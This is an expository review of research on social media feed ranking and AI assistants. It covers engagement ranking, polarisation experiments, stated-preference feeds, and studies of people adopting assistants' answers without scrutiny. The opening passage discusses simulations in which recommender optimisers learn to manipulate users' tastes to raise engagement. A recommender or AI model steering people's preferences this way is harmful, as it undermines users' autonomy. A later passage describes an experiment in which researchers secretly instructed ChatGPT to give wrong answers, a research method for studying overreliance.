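Most of the evidence that planning ahead rewards manipulation comes from simulated users like these. The researchers had to decide how the users' tastes would respond to recommendations, and an optimiser will exploit whatever responses it finds. The simulations show that the incentive exists if real people's tastes change in roughly the same way, but they can't show how much those tastes do change, or that any company's feed has exploited the incentive.

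The scoring rule on X doesn't plan ahead in this sense, since it ranks each post by the predicted responses to that post. But a platform could still end up choosing an algorithm that changes users' tastes. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test different versions of their algorithms on users and keep the ones that retain people best. If one version happened to give users a taste for feuds, and that taste brought them back more often during the trial, the company might adopt it without knowing why it retained more users. This is plausible but remains a conjecture.

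It is also hard to say which changes in preferences are objectionable. A feed that introduces someone to jazz has changed his preferences too, and he may be glad of it. We can't judge the change by comparing him with what he would have become without interference, because any other feed would also have influenced him. Nor can we rely on his later approval if, like the hiring manager, he has absorbed new standards from the software.

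### Do people get what they want?

A defender of engagement-based ranking can say that it gives people what they want, even if they tell researchers otherwise. People choose to reply to insults. Most of the X users in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were on the algorithmic feed, though they could have switched. It is also easier to say that one wants sober journalism than to spend an evening reading it.

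People in Milli's study slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall. But the algorithmic feed was the default, so staying on it is weak evidence of a preference, and choosing one feed over another doesn't show that people like everything in it. People can prefer an algorithmic feed for its better jokes and football posts even if its political posts are worse, which would fit Milli's results.

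Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the defence more directly. They trained one model to predict which news articles a person actually wanted to read, and another to predict which ones they would ideally want to read. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 article posts and then received a recommendation, either from one of the models or chosen at random. The researchers compared the models using the 2,504 people for whom the two would have recommended different articles, such as one on a celebrity paternity scandal versus one with tips on managing money.

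More people chose to read the recommended article when it matched their actual preferences (52% against 40%), and they enjoyed it more. But those whose recommendation matched their ideal preferences felt better off after reading (3.91 against 3.20 on a seven-point scale) and were more likely to think their time was well spent. They also said they would pay more for the service and were slightly more willing to use it again.

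People do want enjoyment, and the first kind of recommendation provides it. The experiment also can't entirely rule out that people rated the money tips highly because they felt they ought to. And everyone had to read the recommended article, whereas on a real site most people who were recommended the money tips would have skipped them. But the experiment does establish that clicks, enjoyment and feeling better off can favour different articles, so building a system to maximise clicks in effect puts clicks ahead of the other two.

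In a second experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his colleagues varied how toxic posts were and asked how much money participants would want for a future task that involved reading similar ones. This measure is less open to the objection that people don't always mean what they say. More toxic posts made people 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The effects on the payment they asked for were mixed, though some toxic posts left them worse off by this measure, according to ProMarket. People may click on toxic posts without wanting more of them, but some apparently don't mind them.

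### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could rank posts by what users say they want to see instead of what they click on. Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly twenty posts that each participant had rated. They gave a post 1 point if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and political hostility than the one chosen by Twitter's algorithm.

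The new feed was less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A tenant who supports the rent cap would see fewer landlords calling her a parasite, and perhaps fewer landlords altogether, but about as many posts calling landlords leeches. The new feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

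This feed is closer to what its users would choose, but it may not help them to reason independently. On Koralus's account, a sound opinion on the rent cap has to survive questions about its effect on building. Landlords are the people most likely to raise those questions, yet a user can sincerely want a feed in which nobody raises them. An earlier study of Facebook found the opposite pattern for groups defined by race or religion. Engagement-based ranking showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and her team suggest that people may avoid political opponents partly on purpose, whereas they favour their own race or religion more by reflex.

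The result may also reflect the posts available more than stated preferences. Each person had only about twenty, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. If polite posts from the other side were rare, participants had little chance to ask for them. A feed drawn from the whole platform might include landlords whom the tenant would be happy to read.

The team also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without political hostility. There were only three possible scores, so ties must have been common and this small change could affect much of the feed. It greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more of their own side's posts. The rule only chose between posts that a person had rated equally, so it didn't override anyone's answers. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as hostile, and some posts, such as a joke about landlords, might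 be hard to judge.

Another option is to ask people about their values once instead of asking about every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much weight their feed gives each value in the survey that Epstein and colleagues used. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein warns that such feeds could end up merely echoing people's tastes, Stanford University reports. The researchers there also suggest promoting posts that express values shared by people who otherwise disagree.

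Platforms already use some stated preferences, from surveys about individual posts and buttons such as "show less". These are much scarcer than clicks and therefore harder to predict, and advertising gives companies a reason to keep people scrolling. But using survey answers in ranking can also help to retain users, according to 18 experts from seven platforms at a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues. On X, the penalty for "not interested" grew by more than a quarter between August and December, which gave that stated preference more influence. The button lets a user say that a post was unwelcome, but not that she would have liked a better argument for the same view.

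## What experiments on feeds show about emotion and judgement

The audit by Milli and colleagues recorded readers' immediate reactions to posts, but a reaction such as anger may fade within hours. Experiments that change people's feeds for days or months can test for lasting effects.

A feed can change what people see, feel, believe and do, and a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in another. A tenant who sees more insults may get angrier without changing her mind about a rent cap. If she does change her mind, it may be because she read a good argument, so a shift in opinion isn't evidence of worse reasoning. Researchers have to test reasoning separately, and few have done so.

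### Facebook's early experiments

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether emotions spread between users. It showed one group fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another group fewer containing negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, but the drop was only about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers counted words without asking anyone how they felt, so people may have held back cheerful posts because they thought it tactless to share them when their friends seemed unhappy, rather than because their own mood had changed.

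The dispute over consent attracted more attention than the result. Facebook hadn't asked these people to take part, and relied on the data policy they had accepted when they joined. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether participants had given informed consent and had been able to opt out.

The company, now called Meta, worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 US election, this time with people who had agreed to take part. In one, the researchers replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. Gauthier and colleagues recount that these users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

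There are two reasons to doubt that this result clears the algorithm of blame. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook temporarily changed its ranking as an emergency measure after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so for part of the experiment the chronological feed was being compared with a stricter algorithm than usual. The participants had also been using ranked feeds for years before the researchers switched them off.

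### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues could test switching feeds in both directions on X, because about a quarter of their participants started on the chronological feed. Seven weeks on the algorithmic feed moved these participants' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

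Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed the same measure by 0.02 SD, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch affected people's party loyalties or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

The direction of the shift matches what the algorithm promoted. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations.

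Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A man who turns on the algorithmic feed might see a post by an activist he has never heard of and follow her. If he later returns to the chronological feed, he will still see her posts, because that feed shows him everyone he follows. Switching off the algorithm for a long-time user therefore leaves much of its past influence in place.

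The data support this explanation. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. At that point, the chronological feed would have shown people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who had switched the algorithm off had not significantly changed whom they followed.

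But the two groups may have reacted differently because they already differed before the experiment. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, though no adjustment can account for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to follow activists, so posts in the algorithmic feed may have led to both the new opinions and the new follows, without one causing the other.

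Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the explanation, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 experiment, deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

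Meta's 2020 experiment therefore can't rule out that its algorithm influenced some users' politics. An algorithm that promoted activists on both sides might push users in opposite directions and produce an average effect of zero. The X experiment doesn't prove that Meta's algorithm had such an influence, because it tested another platform under another owner, and the shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

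The X experiment also cannot show that anyone reasoned badly, because nobody asked participants to defend their new views or tested whether those views would survive an objection. Participants who came to care more about crime may have learned something true about it. However, their new information came less from news organisations and more from activists, which is a reason to worry about its quality.

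### Hostile posts and dislike of the other side

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, so some researchers have altered only its most hostile political content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 American users of X before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The extension left every feed unchanged for three days, then moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their original feeds.

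After a week of seeing 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer". People who saw 23% more such posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, called the result "surprisingly clean" in a comment to Science Media Centre Spain. The direction was consistent, but the interval around each estimate came within 0.2 degrees of zero. Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts shifted feelings about as much as adding a few. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because the researchers chose ones that agreed with the reader's politics, or the true effects may differ more than these estimates suggest.

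The effects on emotion were larger but didn't last. In short surveys that appeared among the posts, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. People shown more hostile posts reported similar increases. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, they found no significant difference. They also found none in time spent on X or in how often people liked and reposted posts.

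This is compatible with the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which polarisation didn't change. The extension removed hostility wherever it came from, whereas a chronological feed still contains plenty of it if the user follows hostile people. Someone who wants to feel less contempt for her opponents may therefore gain little by choosing the chronological feed.

A larger experiment tested whether such changes would last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers for up to six months around the same election. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five new rankings. Two rankings promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, and a fourth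 showed posts that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

The five rankings reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 SD. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person with a new ranking would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 51 times in 100. The gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Individually, only the ranking that also demoted insults (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD) had a significant effect.

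The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. They also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among participants who got extra news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly in the groups that saw added news or challenges to stereotypes. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and about 20 seconds more a day on X.

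Three of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had planned to examine changed significantly. If the new rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, three or more would change significantly in only about one in a hundred experiments. The rankings therefore probably had some effect, but the fall in polarisation is the least certain of the three changes because its statistical evidence was the weakest. All five estimates were in the same direction, which supports the finding, though only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

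Liking one's opponents more does not necessarily improve one's thinking. It might make people readier to listen, but it could equally make them overlook a good reason for distrust. Reranking a feed to make people feel warmer towards the other party is also a form of steering, because the researchers chose the outcome. Their volunteers had agreed to it, but a platform that did the same to all its users without asking them would face the objection Facebook faced in 2014. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

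### What users believe about one another

People can keep their own opinions and still misjudge what everyone else thinks. William Brady and colleagues investigated this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. They recruited 2,000 American users, of whom 1,475 completed the eight-week study around the 2024 election. Participants got an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts.

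According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more outrage and politics than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure, 57.3%, for political posts alone after the election. Because Brady and colleagues had built the algorithm, they could see which part of it was responsible. Posts chosen for their popularity among strangers were consistently more toxic than posts from the user's own network. In the worst period, 15.8% of these popular posts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from the user's network. Much of the hostility in someone's feed may therefore be there because other people clicked on it.

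People on the engagement-based feed came to overestimate how much political opponents disliked each other, but they also underestimated how much others tolerated toxic posts. Before the election, they rated others' acceptance of such posts about five points lower on a 100-point scale than people on the chronological feed did. Brady had expected the opposite. He suggests that toxic posts tend to start fights, which onlookers take as a sign of disapproval. Northwestern University's account quotes Brady describing the tolerance result the other way round, but the study's data support the version in Kellogg Insight.

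The engagement-based feed didn't distort every belief. About 6% of posts on Bluesky were toxic. Before the election, people on the chronological feed overestimated that share by about 33 percentage points, while those on the engagement-based feed, who saw more toxic posts, overestimated it by about 29. Both groups were so wrong that their impressions probably came mostly from sources other than the feed they were using.

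These changes in perception hardly affected people's own attitudes or behaviour. Views on abortion, immigration, gun control and three other issues were about equally extreme in all groups, and the average difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds was under half a point on a 100-point scale. Very few people engaged with toxic posts, and people on the engagement-based feed did so slightly less than people on the chronological one.

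Even so, a false belief about other people can spoil otherwise careful reasoning. A tenant who thinks that every landlord despises her may decide that compromise on the rent cap is impossible and stop considering it. The experiment didn't test whether people reason this way, and it covered two months on a network whose users lean left. After the election, people on the calmer third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people on the engagement-based feed did.

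### Tests of judgement

In *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) tested whether just thinking about sharing news makes people worse at telling true from false. They showed 3,157 Americans true and false headlines about politics and Covid-19, so each judgement could be marked right or wrong. Some participants only judged whether each headline was accurate, while others also said whether they would share it, either before or after judging it.

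Researchers measure this ability, called truth discernment, as the gap between how often people believe true headlines and how often they believe false ones. If people believe 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, the gap is 30 points. In the experiment, people asked about sharing first were 35% worse at telling true from false, and people asked about sharing after each judgement were 18% worse, according to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*. A 35% loss would shrink a 30-point gap to about 20 points.

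People who had thought about sharing believed more of the false headlines and fewer of the true ones. David Rand, one of the researchers, says the evidence points to a more general distraction. He says it doesn't fit the explanation that people called a headline true to appear consistent after saying they would share it. In *Social media*, a commentary on the experiment, Reyna (2023) adds that focusing on accuracy helps people recognise what they already know.

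That suggests asking people about accuracy before they share anything. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* pooled a series of experiments and found that such prompts improved people's choices about what to share by 72%. The absolute gain was small, because people had barely distinguished true from false in the first place. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were only 0.05 more willing to share true headlines than false ones, and the prompts raised the difference to 0.09. Willingness to share false headlines fell by about 10%.

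Part of the apparent carelessness comes from how researchers word their questions. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, found that people distinguished true claims from false ones better when asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, they would share a claim than when asked whether they would consider sharing it. The wording didn't affect judgements of accuracy, so this problem doesn't undermine the main result by Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues.

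Their experiment involved no ranking, however, so a chronological feed with a share button could distract people just as much. Real users also scroll past most posts without deciding whether to share them, while these participants had to consider it for headline after headline. The experiment is evidence that one feature of social media impairs judgement while people are using it, but not that it causes lasting damage.

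### Ranking and the accuracy of beliefs

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing ranking itself. It was first reported at a conference, and a fuller version was published in 2026. First, 497 Americans voted up or down on short posts about six topics. Then 995 others stated a belief on each topic, read three of the posts, and stated their belief again. Three of the topics were predictions that nobody could yet check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

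Participants gave each event a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers scored the outcome as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and measured how much a feed helped or hurt:

change in error = (new belief − outcome)² − (old belief − outcome)²

July 2023 did set the record. If someone moved from 60 to 70 after reading the posts, her error would fall from 1,600 to 900, a change of −700, so the feed would have brought her closer to the truth.

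The experiment compared five ways of choosing the three posts. One picked them at random, and another picked those with the most votes of either kind. Personalised engagement ranking picked the posts most popular with people on the reader's own political side. "Bridging" ranking favoured posts that liberals and conservatives approved of in similar proportions. "Intelligence-based" ranking favoured posts that the other side liked and the reader's own side ignored, and was meant to show people inconvenient facts.

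People rated the posts from personalised engagement ranking as the most insightful, yet this ranking produced less accurate beliefs and less agreement among users than any of the others. Anyone who judges a feed by how informative it feels can therefore be misled. If people mistake posts they agree with for insightful ones, even a feed ranked by users' ratings of quality could make their beliefs less accurate.

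In this experiment, the harm came from showing people what their own side liked, not from engagement ranking as such. Ranking by total votes, up or down, produced more accurate beliefs than intelligence-based ranking did, even though readers found its posts the least civil and the most emotional. An angry post may still be more informative than a polite one that only expresses agreement. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that the intelligence-based feed beat "both random and engagement-based ranking", but this is true only of personalised engagement ranking.

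The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes the effects as potentially large, but this depends on measuring them in an unusual unit, the standard deviation of group averages. Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from the roughly 200 in each condition and compared the groups' averages. Averages vary much less than individuals do, so a difference that is small relative to the variation between people can be large relative to the variation between groups. On individual accuracy, for example, intelligence-based ranking beat personalised engagement ranking by 0.82 SD measured across groups, but only about 0.06 SD measured across people.

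Three predictions are also too few to establish which feed helps people reason. The other two concerned the stock market and President Biden's approval rating, and both turned out false. If share prices had fallen in the last week of July, the same posts and the same reasoning would have received a different score. The effects varied greatly between topics. An experiment would be much more informative if it included fifty predictions or had participants explain why they changed their minds.

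Other research offers less direct evidence. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* describes experiments in which people moved towards the views their feeds repeatedly showed them, and recommends adding some random posts for variety. Seeing a mixture of views gives people more to reason about, but they may still not reason about it.

Some people worry that feeds damage concentration, which all reasoning depends on. In *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues combined 71 studies of short videos like those on TikTok and Instagram. Heavier users did worse on measures of attention, with a correlation of about −0.38, which is fairly strong for psychology. But people who already struggle to concentrate may prefer short videos.

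### Small effects and what they leave out

Some researchers think these results show that the public worries too much. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the average user sees little false or inflammatory content, and that the public blames algorithms too much for what people do see and social media too much for polarisation. Budak also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Its result fits this view fairly well, because six months of deliberately improved feeds reduced polarisation by an amount too small to notice in someone you know.

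Stray and colleagues make their result sound larger by comparing it with the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. Polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of the rise. But almost any effect looks big next to such a small yearly change. The comparison also doesn't show that feeds caused the rise, much of which came before social media.

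But people who see few falsehoods can still see a lot of hostility. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, hostile political posts made up 10.6% of what people saw before the researchers changed their feeds, though the experiment excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. Also, if a feed moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, its average effect would be only 0.02 SD. In that case, a platform would do better to find those users than to change everyone's feed slightly.

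The more fundamental objection is that these experiments barely change what other people write. If a platform stopped rewarding insults for everyone, politicians and journalists might write fewer of them, and their readers might share fewer. The control group also reads posts by people whose own feeds are ranked, so it can't show what people would be like on a platform without ranking. Stray and colleagues therefore expect their rankings to have larger effects if a whole platform adopted them, especially since their extension worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones.

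A little arithmetic shows how much this argument has to assume. Suppose a new ranking lowers polarisation by 0.027 SD directly. The calmer users then write calmer posts, which lower polarisation again by a fraction *r* of the first amount, and so on. The total is:

0.027 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 0.027 ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is a half, the total effect is only 0.054 SD. To reach 0.27 SD, which people might notice, *r* would have to be 0.9, meaning that nearly all of each improvement carries over to the next round. Nobody has measured *r*, but there is some evidence that it is above zero, since people who saw fewer toxic posts in the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his colleagues also wrote fewer.

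This calculation may underestimate the influence of professional authors, because one politician who changes her style can reach a million people. But authors could also cancel the benefit by learning to write contemptuous posts that a classifier rates as compassionate, or by taking their insults to another platform. A company could test for both effects by changing the ranking for whole countries or language communities, randomly chosen, and measuring what people there write as well as what they believe.

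## When an assistant's answer replaces the user's reasoning

Unlike a recommendation feed, an assistant can give a tenant a finished conclusion about the rent cap. What she does with that answer determines how much of the reasoning is her own.

### One boiler, two conversations

Suppose a man's gas boiler is failing and he wonders whether to replace it with a heat pump. He gives an assistant a year of energy bills and asks what each option would cost to run. It calculates that the heat pump would cost £150 a year more. He sees that it has assumed the daytime price of electricity, although he pays much less at night, and asks it to recalculate. This time it calculates that the heat pump would save him £100 a year. He decides that this isn't worth taking up the floors to lay new pipes, and buys another boiler.

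This is cognitive offloading, which means giving part of a mental task to a tool while still judging the result. He did none of the arithmetic, but he knew enough to spot a bad assumption, and he weighed the saving against the disruption himself.

In another version, he asks whether he should get a heat pump, reads that he should stick with gas, and orders a boiler. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender: adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes output that supports the user's judgement from output that replaces it.

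We can judge which of the two he did by asking whether he would have noticed a mistake. He caught one in the first conversation. In the second, he would have ordered the heat pump if the assistant had recommended it on equally thin grounds. We can't judge by the purchase, since he buys the same boiler either way, or by how much work the assistant did.

People can also surrender on purpose. A busy person may decide that checking isn't worth the time, and may be right. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper on software teams, warns that the resulting problems build up unseen. A team that keeps accepting code it hasn't understood may not notice them until something breaks and nobody knows how to fix it.

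### Planting wrong answers

To find out how readily people surrender their reasoning to an assistant, Shaw and Nave needed one that was sometimes deliberately wrong. They gave people seven puzzles whose obvious answers are false. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. If it cost 10p, the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20.

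In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle and always with a short explanation.

People with access to the AI consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 compared with working alone (the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15).

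Access to the AI also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

Shaw and Nave had no record of what participants were thinking, so they inferred surrender from behaviour. They counted it as surrender when someone consulted the AI, got a wrong answer and submitted it. Across their three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, this happened in 73% of the cases where someone consulted the AI and it was wrong.

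That figure probably overstates how much reasoning people gave up. The planted answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10p before the AI gave the same answer gave up little reasoning. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles on which people didn't consult the AI. If access made no difference on those puzzles, the loss was about 27 points on the ones where people did consult it.

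In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate whether or not they had help. Under time pressure, those who used the AI at least twice still solved 71% of the puzzles when the AI was right, but only 12% when it was wrong.

The third experiment tested a remedy. Some of its 450 participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had not just become suspicious of everything, which is a risk with warnings that make people resist persuasion.

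Rewards and feedback were a less complete remedy than those percentages suggest. Each participant also did one puzzle without the AI. People with rewards and feedback solved 64% of these, but only 46% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong. For the control group, the figures were 42% and 31%. Rewards and feedback improved performance on both kinds of puzzle but didn't narrow the gap between them. One unaided puzzle per person is a rough measure, so the apparent widening of the gap may be due to chance. The design also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

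Because the researchers planted the errors, these experiments show how people respond to wrong answers, not how often assistants give them. A good assistant today would rarely get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. The results matter for questions that assistants still get wrong, if people treat those answers the same way.

### After the assistant disappears

Shaw and Nave measured people's performance while they could use the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured it just afterwards, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. This is the study of 1,222 people that the South China Morning Post reported.

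In each of three experiments, some people, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-5 for a series of exercises. The assistant already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone then did three more exercises without the assistant. People could skip any exercise, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
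|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has the largest gap but the weakest design. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues kept only those who had solved at least three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. As a result, the AI group kept weak students who would have been removed from the control group.

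The exclusions could account for nearly the whole result. If the 43 people excluded from the control group had been included and had solved a tenth of the final problems, the group's average would have been about 57%, the same as the AI group's.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in the second experiment. Everyone first attempted three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded only people who got all three wrong or failed an attention check. Similar shares of the two groups dropped out. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the other group lost the AI, in case the change of screen itself upset people. The gap shrank to six points, or 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.36), but remained statistically significant.

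The evidence that people gave up more easily is less consistent. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group skipped 7%. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in four if the AI had no effect. The reading experiment found a small but statistically significant difference, but its skip count included any answer given within five seconds as well as actual skips.

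At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group and slightly better than on their pretest. These results alone don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful.

But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been more motivated or better at fractions to begin with. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group, which had no AI. AI help can't explain that gap, which shows how much differences between people can matter. The four groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was only three easy fraction problems, a crude measure of skill and even more so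 of motivation. To learn whether hints are better, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only hints.

Even the sound part of the result doesn't show that the AI damaged anyone's ability. The control group practised throughout the session and was corrected after each mistake, and one of the three final fraction problems had already appeared in the practice stage. People who copied answers missed that practice, as they would have if they had watched television instead. Still, students normally use an assistant when they would otherwise be practising, so missing practice is a real loss even if the AI had no other effect. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't tell whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

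Longer studies of students suggest that relying on an assistant's answers can reduce learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 students practised maths over a semester. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised performance during practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. A version designed to tutor students did less harm.

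Rismanchian and colleagues analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. There was no detectable change for ten-year-olds. Students also got relatively faster at word problems in unsupervised placement tests, but not in supervised ones.

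The odds of a correct answer to a word problem on supervised tests also fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. If students used to get 70% right, they would now get about 64%. The interval for the fall runs from 2% to 44%, so its size is very uncertain. The records don't show which students used AI, and the study times and test results come from separate datasets. Students pasting in their homework seems to be the best explanation for the whole pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the students who copied are the ones who forgot.

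### Surveys and brain recordings

Some of the best-known research on AI and thinking is much weaker evidence. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). The survey relied on people's own estimates of how much they had thought. Also, someone who trusts an assistant to write a routine email may think less about it because the email needs less thought.

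For *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. PsyPost reports that the measures combined self-ratings with performance tests. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less tended to consult the AI more.

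*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a widely discussed 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, to study 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain moves together, and struggled to quote from what they had just written. Only 18 participants returned for a final session, in which they swapped conditions. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reporting.

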